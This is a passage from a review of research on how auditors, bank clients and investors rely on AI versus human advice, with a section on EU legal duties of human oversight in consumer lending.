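The contrast between the two methods is less certain than it looks because the researchers excluded more people from some groups than others. They dropped 29 of the 199 participants for misidentifying either the source of the evidence or management's method, including 12 of the 47 in the group with the AI and market data but only three of the 50 in the group with the human specialist and staff judgment. This imbalance can undo the benefits of random assignment. With all 199 included, the AI's extra disadvantage under market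 data was no longer significant. The average discount of $4.8 million across both methods is the safer result.

### A detailed memo made the source matter less

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether a fuller explanation would make auditors discount an AI system's evidence less. They gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's specialist estimated $588 million. The two disagreed about travel after the pandemic, which management expected to stay 16% below its historical level and the specialist expected to stay 10% below.

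Some managers received a memo with a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions. Others received the same outline plus a section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast. Their average adjustments, again out of $28 million, were:

| Specialist | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

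With the brief memo, auditors again relied less on the AI than on the human specialist, this time by $6.4 million. With the detailed memo, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Detail seems to have increased reliance on the AI and reduced reliance on the specialist, but neither change was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger than the evidence for either change alone.

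Commerford and Holman explain the result with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. People who have little chance to think a message through tend to judge it by simple cues, such as whether it comes from an expert or a machine. When they can examine the content, these cues matter less.

Commerford and Holman used three indirect measures to check whether the managers had thought harder. Managers with the detailed memo took longer, said they understood the specialist's process better and used more question words, such as "how" and "what", when justifying their adjustments (1.25% of words, compared with 0.91%). All three differences were in the expected direction, but the statistical evidence for each was weak, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.09 even in one-tailed tests. These tests consider only the predicted direction, which halves the p-value.

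The measures of effort are also imperfect. A longer memo takes longer to read even if the auditor doesn't think harder about it, and the word count includes phrases like "know what to expect" that aren't questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that detail changed the auditors' decisions than that it changed their effort.

*On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of a financial reporting dilemma. People followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes moved away from it.

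### Learning systems and uncertain estimates

Describing a system as able to learn can make it more persuasive, as can providing detail. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) compared a learning algorithm with a static one, whose rules stay the same. *The Accounting Review* later published the study, and Gies Business' *Study* (2025) summarizes it. The numbers here come from the 2023 version.

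In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years of experience reviewed an oil and gas company's patent. Management had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system suggested reducing it by a further $10.5 million. The value depended heavily on future gas prices. Auditors saw four price forecasts that either followed steady paths or fluctuated and diverged, with the same average in both versions.

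In the second experiment, 145 people with business degrees, recruited online, estimated the patent's value themselves. The system then gave them a figure 20% lower, and they could revise their estimate. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice directly.

| | Steady forecasts | Diverging forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' adjustment, learning system | $5.7 million | $6.6 million |
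| Auditors' adjustment, static system | $6.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Weight of advice, learning system | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Weight of advice, static system | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Both groups relied more on the learning system when the forecasts diverged. If someone first valued the patent at $10 million and the system estimated $8 million, a weight of 0.75 on the system's estimate gives a final value of $8.5 million, and a weight of 0.63 gives $8.74 million. Among the auditors, the $1.6 million difference was only marginally significant (one-tailed p = 0.06).

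The experiments gave conflicting evidence about the source of the difference. Uncertainty seems to have made auditors rely less on the static system, whereas it made the online participants rely more on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the online participants felt attached to their own estimates and adjusted them further only when the system seemed well suited to the task. The second experiment also measured trust with three questionnaire items. Uncertainty increased trust in the learning system but not in the static one, and greater trust in the learning system was associated with heavier use of its advice.

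This preference is surprising because auditors have to document how they reached their conclusions, and fixed rules are easier to document. But participants read that the learning system could improve over time and discover new predictors, so they had some reason to prefer it when the future was unclear. Neither experiment included a human specialist, so the results don't show whether learning removes AI's disadvantage in the earlier studies.

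Ulla told Gies Business that the way a firm describes a system's capabilities can significantly affect how people rely on it. This helps a firm with a good system, but the same description could make people rely more on a poor one.

### Advice that threatens an auditor's sense of skill

In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, an article for the Illinois CPA Society, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that experienced auditors discount AI-based advice partly to protect their view of themselves as experts. Firms now praise digital skills that many of these auditors lack, so the advice can feel like a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete.

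In two experiments published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skills and others about their strongest.

Next, they judged the discount rate that a client's management used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into its value today, and a lower rate makes an asset look more valuable. An income of $100 million in ten years is worth about $46 million today at 8% and about $39 million at 10%. A human specialist always pointed out that management's rate was aggressive. The specialist had relied either heavily or lightly on AI, but had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion in both cases.

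Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent and the advice worse. Auditors who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice for relying heavily on AI.

The second experiment added a neutral group that wrote about what they saw on their way to work, according to *Study*, a University of Illinois news article (Moone, 2026). Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-heavy advice more weight than the neutral group did, so the benefit did not come only from avoiding an unpleasant exercise. The researchers recruited participants through major Dutch audit firms and had them work on paper, in person, to limit distractions.

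Moone describes the results as very strong, but neither article gives sample sizes or effect sizes. The abstract of an earlier version (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025, in *Coping with changing skill requirements*) doesn't give them either. A firm therefore can't use these accounts to estimate how much the exercise would change its auditors' adjustments.

The discount could also reflect sensible caution rather than professional identity, because writing about weak IT skills may remind auditors that they can't check AI-based work. However, writing about other strengths removed the discount, even though it doesn't make anyone better at checking AI. Auditors also thought less of the specialist with no evidence other than the specialist's use of AI. Both findings fit self-protection better than careful doubt, though confidence could simply make people more willing to accept advice they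 can't check.

Interest in digital change may also matter. *AI in auditing*, from the University of Hamburg, describes a study in which auditors' position, experience and involvement in digital projects influenced how they judged AI's benefits. This could reflect professional identity, but people who work on such projects also know more about the tools.

Peecher and colleagues suggest that firms combine AI training with recognition of traditional audit skills. According to Moone, they also recommend calling the training "skill building", because "upskilling" can imply that people lack expertise. The published summaries report no test of the new name.

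### When discounting is a mistake

If two auditors see the same evidence about the same bank and propose very different adjustments, at least one of them is probably giving it the wrong weight. It isn't obvious which one, because none of the experiments had a known correct adjustment. The problem may be that auditors trusted the human specialist too much. There is a hint of this in Commerford and Holman's results, where auditors appeared to rely less on the human specialist once they saw more detail.

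A new AI system may also deserve less weight than an established specialist. The experiments described the AI system and the human specialist in similar terms to hold the quality of the advice constant, but an auditor may doubt an employer's praise for a tool it has spent heavily on. Only 4% of the senior auditors in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* had worked with AI on an audit, and the group as a whole worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the human specialist's.

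The researchers concluded that these worries were not the main cause of the discount, because their results remained significant after they controlled for perceived expertise and objectivity. But with these controls, the source of the evidence explained about two thirds less of the variation, so beliefs about competence may account for much of the average discount. However, participants rated expertise and objectivity after choosing an adjustment, so some may have been justifying the decision they had made.

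Auditors also face legal and regulatory consequences if they get an estimate wrong. They have to document their reasons and persuade management to accept an adjustment, and the seniors thought this would be harder with evidence from AI. An auditor could therefore believe the system and still propose a smaller adjustment than its estimate implies. But accountability can also encourage auditors to rely on the system, since regulators have criticized them for disregarding specialists who contradict management. An auditor who ignored an approved system's warning of a $28 million overstatement would have to justify that decision. None of these experiments varied accountability, so they can't show which pressure is stronger.

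Whatever an auditor's reason for doubting the AI, it is odd to respond by accepting more of management's figure. Peecher and colleagues point out that auditors who discounted the AI's advice became less sceptical of an aggressive estimate. A careful auditor could instead ask how the system reached its result, have a person recheck some of the loans or question management about the missing price index. The bank and insurance experiments recorded only the size of the adjustment, so they don't show whether an auditor wanted to investigate or had dismissed the evidence.

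It is easier to tell whether an auditor is wrong to discount an AI system's evidence when the system has a track record. In *Warranty Provisions*, Becker and Schölzel (2025) used data from a large European manufacturer and found that machine-learning models consistently outperformed human estimates of future warranty costs. An auditor who routinely marked down such a model's figures would probably make worse judgments, but a result from one manufacturer's warranties is weak evidence of how well a model would value a bank's collateral.

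The experiments also don't test how auditors respond to bad AI advice. The firm's evidence always deserved serious attention, so anything that increased reliance on the AI looked like an improvement. Detailed memos, learning algorithms and reminders of an auditor's strengths could all do harm if they made bad advice equally persuasive. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found audit firms prepared to manage automation bias, complacency and loss of skills by controlling the use of AI tools and training junior auditors. Researchers could measure how often auditors reject good advice and accept bad advice by giving each auditor several cases with known outcomes and making the AI wrong in some of them.

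### Effort was mostly left unmeasured

The papers and summaries report no NASA-TLX scores or ratings of frustration or time pressure. Commerford and Holman came closest to measuring effort with their three indirect signs. Ulla and Commerford used time only to exclude unsuitable responses, such as those from 22 auditors who spent more than 15 minutes on a single screen and 35 online participants who finished in under nine minutes.

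The managers in Commerford and Holman's study took a median of about 23 minutes to complete one case. In a real audit, a manager may have many estimates to review before a deadline. Auditors might then leave a detailed memo unread and could go back to judging the evidence by its source. An experiment could test this by giving auditors several memos and too little time to read them all.

Long-term effects on motivation are another gap. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test their prediction that handing work to generative AI makes auditors less motivated and worsens their judgment on the next task. If they are right, a tool that saves effort on one part of an audit could lead to mistakes in another part done without it.

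## Bank clients and private investors who receive AI advice

Auditors gave an AI system's evidence less weight than a human specialist's, although they were trained to examine it. Bank clients and private investors usually know less than their advisers, so they have to judge advice partly by who gives it and how it sounds. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that clients at one of Germany's largest savings banks followed advice from a banker who worked with an AI more often than advice from the AI alone, although the two were right equally often.

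### How the savings bank produced its advice

The bank was considering letting its clients invest in personal loans. For the experiment, the researchers used old loans with known outcomes from a lending website. They trained a neural network on about a million of these loans, using seven details such as the loan amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. The network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans it was not trained on.

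Twenty-seven bankers from two branches then produced the joint advice. Each judged ten loans alone, then saw the AI's risk rating for each and made a final recommendation. They earned €10 for each correct answer among two randomly chosen recommendations. Seeing the rating moved their judgments closer to the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

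In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 clients who were visiting the branches, and the analysis covers 130 of them. Each client considered the same ten loans, with €100 to invest or keep for each one, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. At least one client in ten would be paid the real outcome of one decision. The researchers randomly divided the clients into three groups:

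- 45 received the AI's advice.
- 42 received the joint advice and read that it came from a banker who had worked with AI.
- 43 received the same joint advice but read only that it came from a banker.

For each loan, the joint advice was the bankers' most common answer, although clients believed it came from one person. Pooling answers removes individual bankers' odd mistakes, so a single banker's advice would probably be less consistent. The joint advice and the AI's advice were each right about seven of the ten loans. Their recommendations differed on two loans and their risk ratings on six.

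### Clients followed the banker more often

On the four loans for which the two kinds of advice were identical, clients followed the banker and AI 79% of the time and the AI alone 68% of the time. Yang and colleagues estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between clients and loans. Their statistical model gave every combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so this estimate also depends almost entirely on those four loans.

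Following advice more often is only useful if the advice is good. Suppose clients follow 68% of the AI's recommendations and 79% of the banker's, regardless of whether the recommendations are right. If 70% of the advice is right, clients make the correct decision 57% of the time with the AI and 62% with the banker. But clients also accept more wrong recommendations with the banker, so if only 40% of the advice were right, involving the banker would lower their accuracy from 46% to 44%. Yang and colleagues warn about this risk, but they don't separately report how often clients followed right and wrong advice.

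Clients reportedly earned 45% more with the joint advice. This figure probably overstates the gain, because the calculation uses logarithms, which give total losses enormous weight. For example, if a defaulted loan paid nothing and every other choice paid about €100, avoiding eight more total losses in every 100 decisions would produce the 45% figure, but average earnings would rise by only about €8 per decision, or roughly a tenth.

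### Was it emotional trust?

Yang and colleagues argue that clients felt more comfortable with a banker involved, rather than expecting better advice. Their first piece of evidence comes from the group that received the joint advice but thought it came from a banker alone. This group followed the advice about five points more often than clients who knew about both the banker and the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If clients had believed that bankers and AI make a good team, those who knew about both should have followed the advice more often, so the result counts against that belief. But clients may still have thought that bankers were better than AI at judging loans.

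A follow-up experiment in 2024 tested that possibility with the same ten loans and 87 German-speaking participants recruited online. Everyone received identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% when it came from the AI alone, a gap of about seven points after adjustment. Before learning who would advise them, they had guessed that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time, so an expectation of greater accuracy is unlikely to explain why they followed the banker more often.

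Participants also rated their cognitive trust (belief in the adviser's competence) and emotional trust (comfort in relying on the adviser). Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, involving a banker raised emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed more of the advice.

This is weak evidence that emotional trust matters more than cognitive trust. On average, involving a banker raised emotional and cognitive trust by nearly the same amount (0.31 and 0.34 points), and neither rise was statistically significant. Emotional trust stood out only in its link with uncertainty, one of five such links the researchers tested. Participants also gave these ratings after their final decisions, so some may have reported trusting an adviser because they had just followed the advice.

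The evidence on risk from savings-bank clients is similarly uncertain. Involving a banker raised agreement by 21 points for riskier loans and nine points for safer ones, and only the first increase was statistically significant. But the 12-point difference between the two increases has a standard error of roughly nine points, so the effect may have been the same for both kinds of loan.

### A cheerful adviser and a cautious one

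An AI adviser can also sound reassuring when no banker is involved. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university to test whether an adviser's personality affects how people judge it and how well they choose shares (*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*).

Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. A language model acting as adviser first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences. The participant discussed four shares with the model, one at a time, and then ranked them. A financial expert had already scored how well each share met the investor's three criteria, so the researchers could compare each participant's ranking with those scores.

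Half the participants compared an adviser that had notes from the interview with one that didn't. The other half compared two advisers that both had notes but followed different personality instructions. The "extroverted" adviser was also meant to be agreeable, open and emotionally stable, while the "conscientious" one was meant to be reserved and more anxious, so any difference in results between them could come from traits other than extroversion.

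The table shows the average correlation between participants' rankings and the expert's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and random rankings average 0. The researchers counted an interview as successful if it captured more than half of the investor's preferences.

| Adviser | All participants | After a successful interview | After an unsuccessful interview |
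|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.11 | – | – |
| With notes | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| With notes, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| With notes, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Accurate notes on people's preferences helped them, but wrong notes seem to have steered them towards unsuitable shares. The model captured 70% of preferences on average, but only 53% for an investor who liked risk. A human expert captured 85%. The model sometimes invented preferences, and participants sometimes gave it wrong information because they confused growth shares with value shares. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. A newer model should invent fewer preferences, but it would still have to notice when a client has misunderstood a question.

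Participants seemed unable to tell whether an adviser had notes about them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser without notes 5.76 for understanding their needs and the adviser with notes 5.72. They may have assumed that both remembered the interview. Even so, clients who can't tell when an adviser has no notes about them are unlikely to notice errors in the notes it does have.

According to the abstract, participants felt more satisfaction and emotional trust with the extroverted adviser, even though it gave worse advice. The detailed results support only part of this:

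| Rating out of 7 | Conscientious | Extroverted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, all participants | 5.27 | 5.58 | 0.18 |
| Emotional trust, all participants | 5.04 | 5.15 | 0.60 |
| Emotional trust, successful interviews only | 4.71 | 5.24 | 0.03 |
| Intention to use, all participants | 4.89 | 5.46 | 0.005 |

The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. Emotional trust differed significantly only among people whose interviews had succeeded with both advisers, and the published averages are consistent with a group of only 17 people. The evidence that participants preferred to use the extroverted adviser again is much stronger.

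The claim that its advice was worse is also uncertain. Takayanagi and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the correlations of 0.12 and 0.26. Each person ranked only four shares, so luck can change an individual correlation a lot. A gap this size between two groups of about 30 would not be surprising even if the advisers were equally helpful.

The wording of the advice makes the claim more plausible. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on a share's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants called it clear, assertive and cheerful, and called the conscientious one analytical but less confident. Investors may well prefer the extroverted adviser, especially if the conscientious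 one's warnings make the decision harder.

Using either adviser took some effort. The interview averaged about 15 turns and the discussion of each share about 18, for a total of nearly 90. The researchers did not measure workload, so it is not clear whether the cheerful adviser also felt like less work.

### The same recommendation in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, separated the style of advice from its label. They wrote eight personal-finance scenarios, covering topics such as emergency savings, credit-card debt and a portfolio with too much in one company. For each, they prepared the same recommendation in three styles. The AI version was neutral and analytical. The expert version was measured and professional, with more about trade-offs and long-term plans. The online-community version was informal and drew on personal experience.

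Researchers randomly assigned 285 US adults to see advice with correct source labels, no labels or false labels. A false label might, for example, attribute advice in the AI style to a certified financial planner. Each person rated four pieces of advice on different scenarios, for a total of 1,140 ratings.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each of the two human styles changed people's judgements compared with the AI style, and how much the expert label changed them compared with no label.

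| Judgement | Expert style | Online-community style | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, well reasoned and relevant | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Harmful or misleading | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| From a knowledgeable source | +0.14 | −0.17 | +0.23 |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Style mainly affected how people judged the advice itself, including how safe it seemed. The expert label had its largest effect on how knowledgeable the source seemed. Labelling advice as coming from AI or an online community did not significantly affect any of these judgements.

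The expert style raised trust by about 0.19 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by about 0.17. The expert label had similar effects (0.18 and 0.21), although its effect on trust was not statistically significant. Every participant saw all three styles, but only some saw labels, so the experiment measured the effects of style more precisely. The difference in significance therefore does not show that style matters more than labels.

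Participants also ranked the three versions of the advice for a new scenario. The expert version came first for 47% of them, the online-community version for 29% and the AI version for 24%. The order was the same among people who saw no labels. Only 7% said the source had influenced their ranking, but about a third of participants saw no source. People can also misjudge what influences them, as Cau and Spano's loan participants seem to have done with AI confidence.

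The advice was not perfectly matched across styles. Three independent readers agreed that the main facts and recommendations were the same, but in five of the eight scenarios they found possibly important extra information, mostly in the online-community version. A personal story about someone who ran out of savings can change how good the advice seems without changing what it recommends. The researchers also deliberately made the AI style neutral, although a language model can write in the expert style too.

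That professional style is easy to imitate, which is a reason for concern. All the recommendations were meant to be sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether professional wording makes people accept bad advice.

### Why the ratings don't show that trust causes reliance

In Kapadia and colleagues' data, trust was the best predictor of intended reliance. With their other ratings held constant, people who reported one standard deviation more trust were 0.59 standard deviations more willing to follow the advice. The ratings, style, label and scenario together explained 83% of the variation in this willingness, compared with 15% for style, label and scenario alone.

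The experiment does not show that making clients trust a bank's AI more would make them follow it more, because it randomised styles and labels, not trust. Participants also rated trust and reliance together, on the same seven-point scale, using two very similar questions. One asked whether they would trust the advice in that situation, and the other whether they would feel comfortable following it.

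Trust in advice can predict reliance on it without causing that reliance. Suppose two people read a recommendation to pay off a credit card before investing. One was already planning to do this and rates both trust and reliance 6. The other dislikes the idea and rates both 3. Their earlier opinions caused these ratings, so a badge that raised the second person's trust to 5 might not make that person any more willing to pay off the card. Someone could also decide to follow the advice first and then report trust in it to be consistent.

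Kapadia and colleagues found the same link when they compared different pieces of advice rated by the same person, so it cannot come only from some people giving high ratings to everything. A person's general impression of each piece of advice could still drive all their ratings of it. The researchers describe the links as associations and do not claim that trust caused reliance.

An experiment that changes trust alone would be hard to design, because almost anything that makes people trust advice also changes what they think of its quality. A bank can more easily test a specific design change, such as adding a badge. It could randomly show or hide the badge and record how much clients invest when the advice is good and when it is bad.

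### Trust after an error

Real clients also learn from experience with an adviser. In an early simulation, Maier, Menold and McComb (*The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, 2022) had 45 people invest for 30 turns, either choosing among four shares themselves or handing some of the money to an AI. The researchers called the proportion of money handed over "trust", although it measures reliance.

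People changed this share only about once every three turns. When they did, an AI return ten points higher than their own was associated with an increase of about 11 or 12 percentage points. The gap in returns explained only 14% of the variation in these changes. Maier and colleagues suggest that people were biased towards keeping their earlier choices. But stock prices moved at random, and the researchers had programmed the AI to do worse more often when people gave it more money. One good turn therefore did not reliably predict another, and leaving the share unchanged was not obviously a mistake.

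Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, used questionnaires to study trust among South Koreans aged 20 to 50 who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 people read identical recommendations from either an AI adviser or certified experts with more than ten years' experience. Those who read the AI's advice rated their trust in the adviser at 4.79 out of 7, compared with 4.44 among those who read the experts' advice. The AI group was also more willing to keep using its adviser (4.63 against 4.12).

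This result is the opposite of the one at the German savings bank. The Korean participants filled in an online form about imaginary investments, while the German clients had visited a branch and could win real money. People who visit a branch may like bankers more than most people do. People may also say that they trust an AI but hesitate to follow its advice when money is at stake.

In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice from a human or an AI. In the second round, about a third of them saw a good result. The rest learned that the recommended fund had lost money, and half of this group then received an explanation citing causes such as falling biotech shares, global interest rates and too little diversification. The explanation also included guidance for future investments.

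The error lowered trust sharply in the second round, by about 0.95 points on the seven-point scale compared with accurate advice. But by the third round, trust was higher than at the start in every group:

| Second round | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

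In Han and Ko's study, the explanation made almost no difference to final trust. Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because people who received one recovered more between the second and third rounds. This is hard to accept because the two groups that saw an error started at nearly the same level of trust and ended at nearly the same level. They can only have recovered by very different amounts if their trust already differed in the second round. The explanation could not have caused that difference because, according to the described procedure, people gave their second-round ratings before they saw it.

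Trust also rose when the adviser had made no error. People may have become familiar with the adviser, or a better third round may have mattered more than the explanation. Three short rounds in one sitting can't show how long a client would remember a real loss.

The fall in trust did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers who made the same mistake. People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more later, but this effect was small.

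A fund can lose money after sensible advice, so a stronger reaction to a loss isn't necessarily a better one. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of making at least one mistake in three recommendations. A client who leaves after the first loss could easily be leaving a good adviser, and a convincing explanation could keep a client with a bad one. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would need to give some people a reliable adviser and others an unreliable one, provide both groups with the same explanation after a loss, and track whether each group keeps following the advice.

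## Legal duties of human oversight in lending and the conditions reviewers work under

Loan applicants cannot ignore a bank's decision the way a savings-bank client can ignore a recommendation to invest. European law gives applicants some protection against fully automated decisions, and from December 2027 it will also require human oversight of many of the systems that assess them.

### Article 22 and the reviewer who only signs

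Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

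Lenders might try to avoid the rules on decisions made "solely" by automated means by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a score from Schufa, a German credit agency, could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interpret the ruling to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts the recommendation. This interpretation is sensible, but the court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank whose staff follow the score in 97% of cases therefore can't tell from the ruling alone whether it complies.

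Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the rewrite would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

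### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 22 requires a person in some decisions but specifies little about what that person must be able to do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific about systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider must make it possible for overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

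Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides these responsibilities. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the context in which people work also causes the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many applications an analyst must process in a given time.

They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. A bank can document that its staff sat through a presentation on automation bias much more easily than it can show that the presentation changed any decisions. Cau and Spano's participants thought the AI's confidence had little influence on them, yet they agreed with its advice far more often when it was confident. An analyst who passes a quiz on automation bias could also fail to notice this influence.

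*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) also weakened the Act's general duty on staff training. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Credit uses that count as high-risk

McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that Annex III of the Act lists evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons and establishing their credit scores as high-risk uses, with an exception for fraud detection. The entry does not cover a system that scores a limited company for a business loan, because it applies only to natural persons.

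The Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they limit the fraud exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. The exception doesn't cover money-laundering checks, but these often fall outside the credit entry anyway because they don't usually assess creditworthiness. Systems that calculate how much capital a bank needs against its loans to individuals also typically fall outside the credit entry, depending on what else the bank uses them for.

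The general exemption in Article 6(3) might cover a tool that sorts scanned payslips, but it is very unlikely to cover credit scoring. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* lists among the exempt systems those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. However, the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and using personal data to predict whether someone will repay is clearly profiling.

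Some lending systems may also fall outside the Act because they only execute rules defined by people, which the Act's preamble says the definition of AI should not cover. The bank systems that Züger and colleagues studied, for example, apply rules written by management and do not use machine learning. A bank's own rules could therefore be outside the Act even if they use a statistical credit score that the Act covers. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and applies to simple rules as well as neural networks.

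The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published in the Official Journal nine days earlier, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these include credit assessment. According to the regulation, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, a bank that scores personal loans must comply with Article 22 but has another year to prepare for Article 14.

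European guidance from 2026 gives banks little help with that preparation. The Commission's draft guidelines explain which systems the Act covers, not how to oversee them. In a March opinion on the amendments, the European Central Bank (2026) called for a streamlined framework so that banks can comply with both the AI Act and banking law. The opinion does not address how a bank should test the people who review its automated decisions.

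### One loan application in a German bank

Züger and colleagues studied what affects these reviewers in practice. They searched the literature, then held a roundtable with 13 experts and interviewed 19 more in 13 sessions. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs including consulting, auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers and representatives of Schufa and of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. The researchers coded 694 interview passages and used them to map who does what when someone applies for a consumer loan of up to about €1 million.

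One adviser described a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. His pension would begin in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap. But the bank's system could not represent this, so it treated him as having no income.

Their application would pass through these stages:

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
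| The couple fill in the form | Front-desk adviser, if they apply at a branch | Correct mistakes and notice that the form leaves out the severance payment |
| A credit agency supplies a score | The couple, if the agency's data are wrong | The data, but not the scoring method |
| The bank's rules produce a green, yellow or red light | Management, before any application arrives | The rules for everyone |
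| Green or red light | Front-desk adviser, in exceptional cases | Start a manual process outside the system |
| Yellow light | Risk analyst | Reassess the case and make the decision |
| The bank sends its answer | The couple, by contesting it | Get a person to look again |

The strongest safeguard in this process is the yellow light, which means that the rules don't lead to a clear decision. A risk analyst then takes over and can decide largely independently of the recommendation. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation for other automated decisions too.

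It probably would not have helped the couple, though. The adviser expected the system to reject such a case every time, so their application would get a red light and would not automatically go to an analyst. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the institute's plain-language account of the research, explains that front-desk staff are not authorized to decide clear cases, except when they arrange an individual solution. Applicants who most need a second opinion could therefore be the least likely to get one.

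Whether applicants get an exception also depends on luck. Another adviser recalled thinking that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a colleague suggested processing their application manually. Nobody would have suggested this to parents who applied online, and one interviewee complained that the online forms don't even have a free-text field. Red-light rejections also seem most open to challenge under Article 22, because the employee who passes on the answer adds almost nothing to it.

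### What decides whether a reviewer can change an outcome

Züger and colleagues identified seven factors that concern reviewers and seven that concern the technology, along with outside pressures such as a shortage of skilled staff. Authority is the most basic factor. Risk analysts have a lot of it and front-desk advisers have little, but the researchers warn that more freedom doesn't guarantee better decisions. One adviser described a colleague who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. The colleague may have been relying on useful experience or on prejudice, and the customer would find it hard to challenge either.

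Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. Front-desk advisers get it by talking to applicants, but an analyst who receives only the completed form has the same incomplete data the system used to make its recommendation. Poorly designed screens make this worse by hiding details or leaving no place to enter them.

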